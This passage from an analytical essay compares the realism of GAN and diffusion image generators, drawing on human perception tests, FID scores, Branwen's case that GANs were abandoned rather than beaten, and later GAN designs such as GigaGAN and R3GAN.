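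Kamali and colleagues did not test any GANs. If half the images had been real, the human error rate on their portraits would have been about 28%, well below the 51.8% for StyleGAN2 in Nightingale and Farid's test. The two sets of pictures differed too much for a direct comparison, because Kamali and colleagues' portraits showed the torso as well as the face and came from several models. Still, nothing in these results suggests that text-to-image portraits had become more realistic than StyleGAN2's by 2024.

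### Realism on complex scenes

Realism and generality are hard to separate for crowds or people in motion, because learning to draw these subjects largely means learning to draw them convincingly. A model that tangles the guests' limbs can't really draw a wedding. If text-to-image models learned to draw thousands of such subjects convincingly, part of their advance was in realism, even if portraits became no more realistic.

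The human tests suggest that such an improvement took place. In 2019, viewers misjudged only 2.2% of the pictures in a test of BigGAN's untruncated baseball players. Half the pictures were real, so viewers mistook at most 4.4% of the generated ones for real. In Kamali's experiment, people mistook 26.6% of the generated pictures of candid groups for real.

Selection explains part of that difference, because the BigGAN images were drawn at random. Adjusting for the 8 points that Kamali and colleagues measured for originals of similar difficulty would reduce the 26.6% to about 19%, and including the images they excluded would lower it further. Their viewers had also passed only a simple attention check with one obviously generated image, while BigGAN's viewers had passed a harder test at spotting fakes. The remaining gap is still wide, and the newer models had the harder task, because pictures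 of candid groups contain more people than the typical picture of a baseball player.

The ImageNet scores show a less dramatic change. *StyleGAN-XL* (2022) reports better FIDs than earlier diffusion models at every image size tested. In December of that year, *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* introduced DiT, a diffusion model with a slightly better FID than StyleGAN-XL at 256×256 (2.27 against 2.30). At 512×512, StyleGAN-XL still had the better score (2.41 against 3.04).

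People may judge the images differently than FID does. *StudioGAN* (2022) compared StyleGAN-XL with ADM, a diffusion model that OpenAI presented in 2021. StyleGAN-XL had the lower FID, but ADM had higher precision and recall, and the paper found ADM's images more plausible, with more faithful overall structure. This last finding came from the researchers' own inspection, but it concerns the kind of fault that FID tends to miss.

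ADM took no written descriptions, so its better structure can't have come from text. It also came out about a year before DALL-E 2. Some of the gain in realism therefore came before the text-to-image models of 2022 and did not depend on their ability to follow prompts.

DALL-E 2 did not make complex scenes fully realistic either. Swimmer963 found that some of its animal close-ups could pass for photographs at a glance, but that its city skylines were tolerable if nobody looked closely at the details. Even in 2026, viewers in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* preferred real ImageNet photographs to images from the best generator tested.

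The second part of the claim therefore works well for portraits and less well for everything else. Between 2018 and 2024, realism spread to subjects that GANs had drawn badly. We can't tell from the available tests how much of that happened in 2022, because none of them showed the same viewers crowds generated by a GAN and by DALL-E 2.

### Did diffusion beat GANs?

Branwen argues in *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned* that a GAN could have done what DALL-E 2 did. If he is right, the advance of 2022 owes less to diffusion and more to text, varied data and computing power. He accepts that diffusion models had better image quality when he wrote, but disputes the usual explanation that GANs are too unstable to train on huge and varied datasets.

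Branwen's main evidence is that BigGAN trained more stably on the JFT-300M dataset than on ImageNet. If instability were a basic limit, he argues, a larger and more varied dataset should have made it worse. Andrew Brock, who led the BigGAN work, told Branwen he had stopped because his interests changed, not because the method ran into trouble. Branwen also asked other researchers for examples of large GANs that had failed and received none.

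In 2020, Branwen and other volunteers in a group called Tensorfork trained GANs on a mixture of about 110 million images, including faces, anime and ordinary photographs. Both StyleGAN2 and BigGAN trained stably, but StyleGAN2 mostly produced "suggestive blobs" because the features that made it so reliable on faces also restricted what it could learn. BigGAN kept improving, but a software bug held it back and the group stopped before training finished.

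These experiments support Branwen on stability more than on quality, because a network can train without collapsing and still produce poor pictures. Goodfellow, by contrast, largely blamed the decline of GANs on the difficulty of training two networks together.

Later research gives each of them some support. GigaGAN, a text-to-image GAN from 2023, showed that GANs could draw many kinds of subject from written descriptions. Branwen had seen no reason why they couldn't. Huang and colleagues count GigaGAN among the leading GANs, but point out that its basic design, inherited from StyleGAN, still resembled DCGAN's from 2015. Diffusion models were by then built on much newer designs. This fits Branwen's account of GANs as a neglected method, but it doesn't show that GigaGAN's pictures were as good as a diffusion model's.

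Huang's team also confirmed the instability by training small GANs on images that combined handwritten digits in 1,000 possible ways. With the loss used in StyleGAN, including the R1 penalty on photographs, training soon broke down. Adding the same penalty for generated images made training stable, but the generator produced only 693 of the combinations.

They fixed this with a "relativistic" loss. An ordinary discriminator can separate all photographs from all generated images with a single boundary, so the generator can improve its score by pushing every image just across it, even if the images are alike. The relativistic version pairs each generated image with a photograph and trains on the difference between their scores:

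$$D(G(z)) - D(x)$$

If a photograph scores 3 and a generated image scores 1, the difference is −2, and adding 5 to both scores doesn't change it. The loss compares generated images with many individual photographs, which makes it harder for the generator to leave out part of the dataset. With this loss and both penalties, the generator produced all 1,000 combinations.

The team then rebuilt StyleGAN2 around the new loss as R3GAN. They removed its mapping network, styles, noise and other special parts, and replaced the old layers with more modern ones. R3GAN lowered FID on FFHQ at 256×256 from 3.78 to 2.75 with networks of about the same size. In late 2025, *UCD* reported lowering R3GAN's score from 2.09 to 1.80 on a different benchmark, where StyleGAN2 had scored 21.32.

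GANs therefore still had much room to improve when most researchers turned to diffusion. Small benchmarks can't show whether they would have kept pace with diffusion models given the same data and computing power. Branwen himself noted that the few existing comparisons of how much computing power each needed to reach the same quality were poor, and that nobody had measured how GANs improve with scale.

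GANs keep one clear advantage, which is speed. A GAN makes an image in one run of its network, while EDM needed 79 runs for a 64×64 face. D2O-F, which has the best score at that size in the table above, is the trained EDM model retrained with a discriminator to generate each face in a single run.
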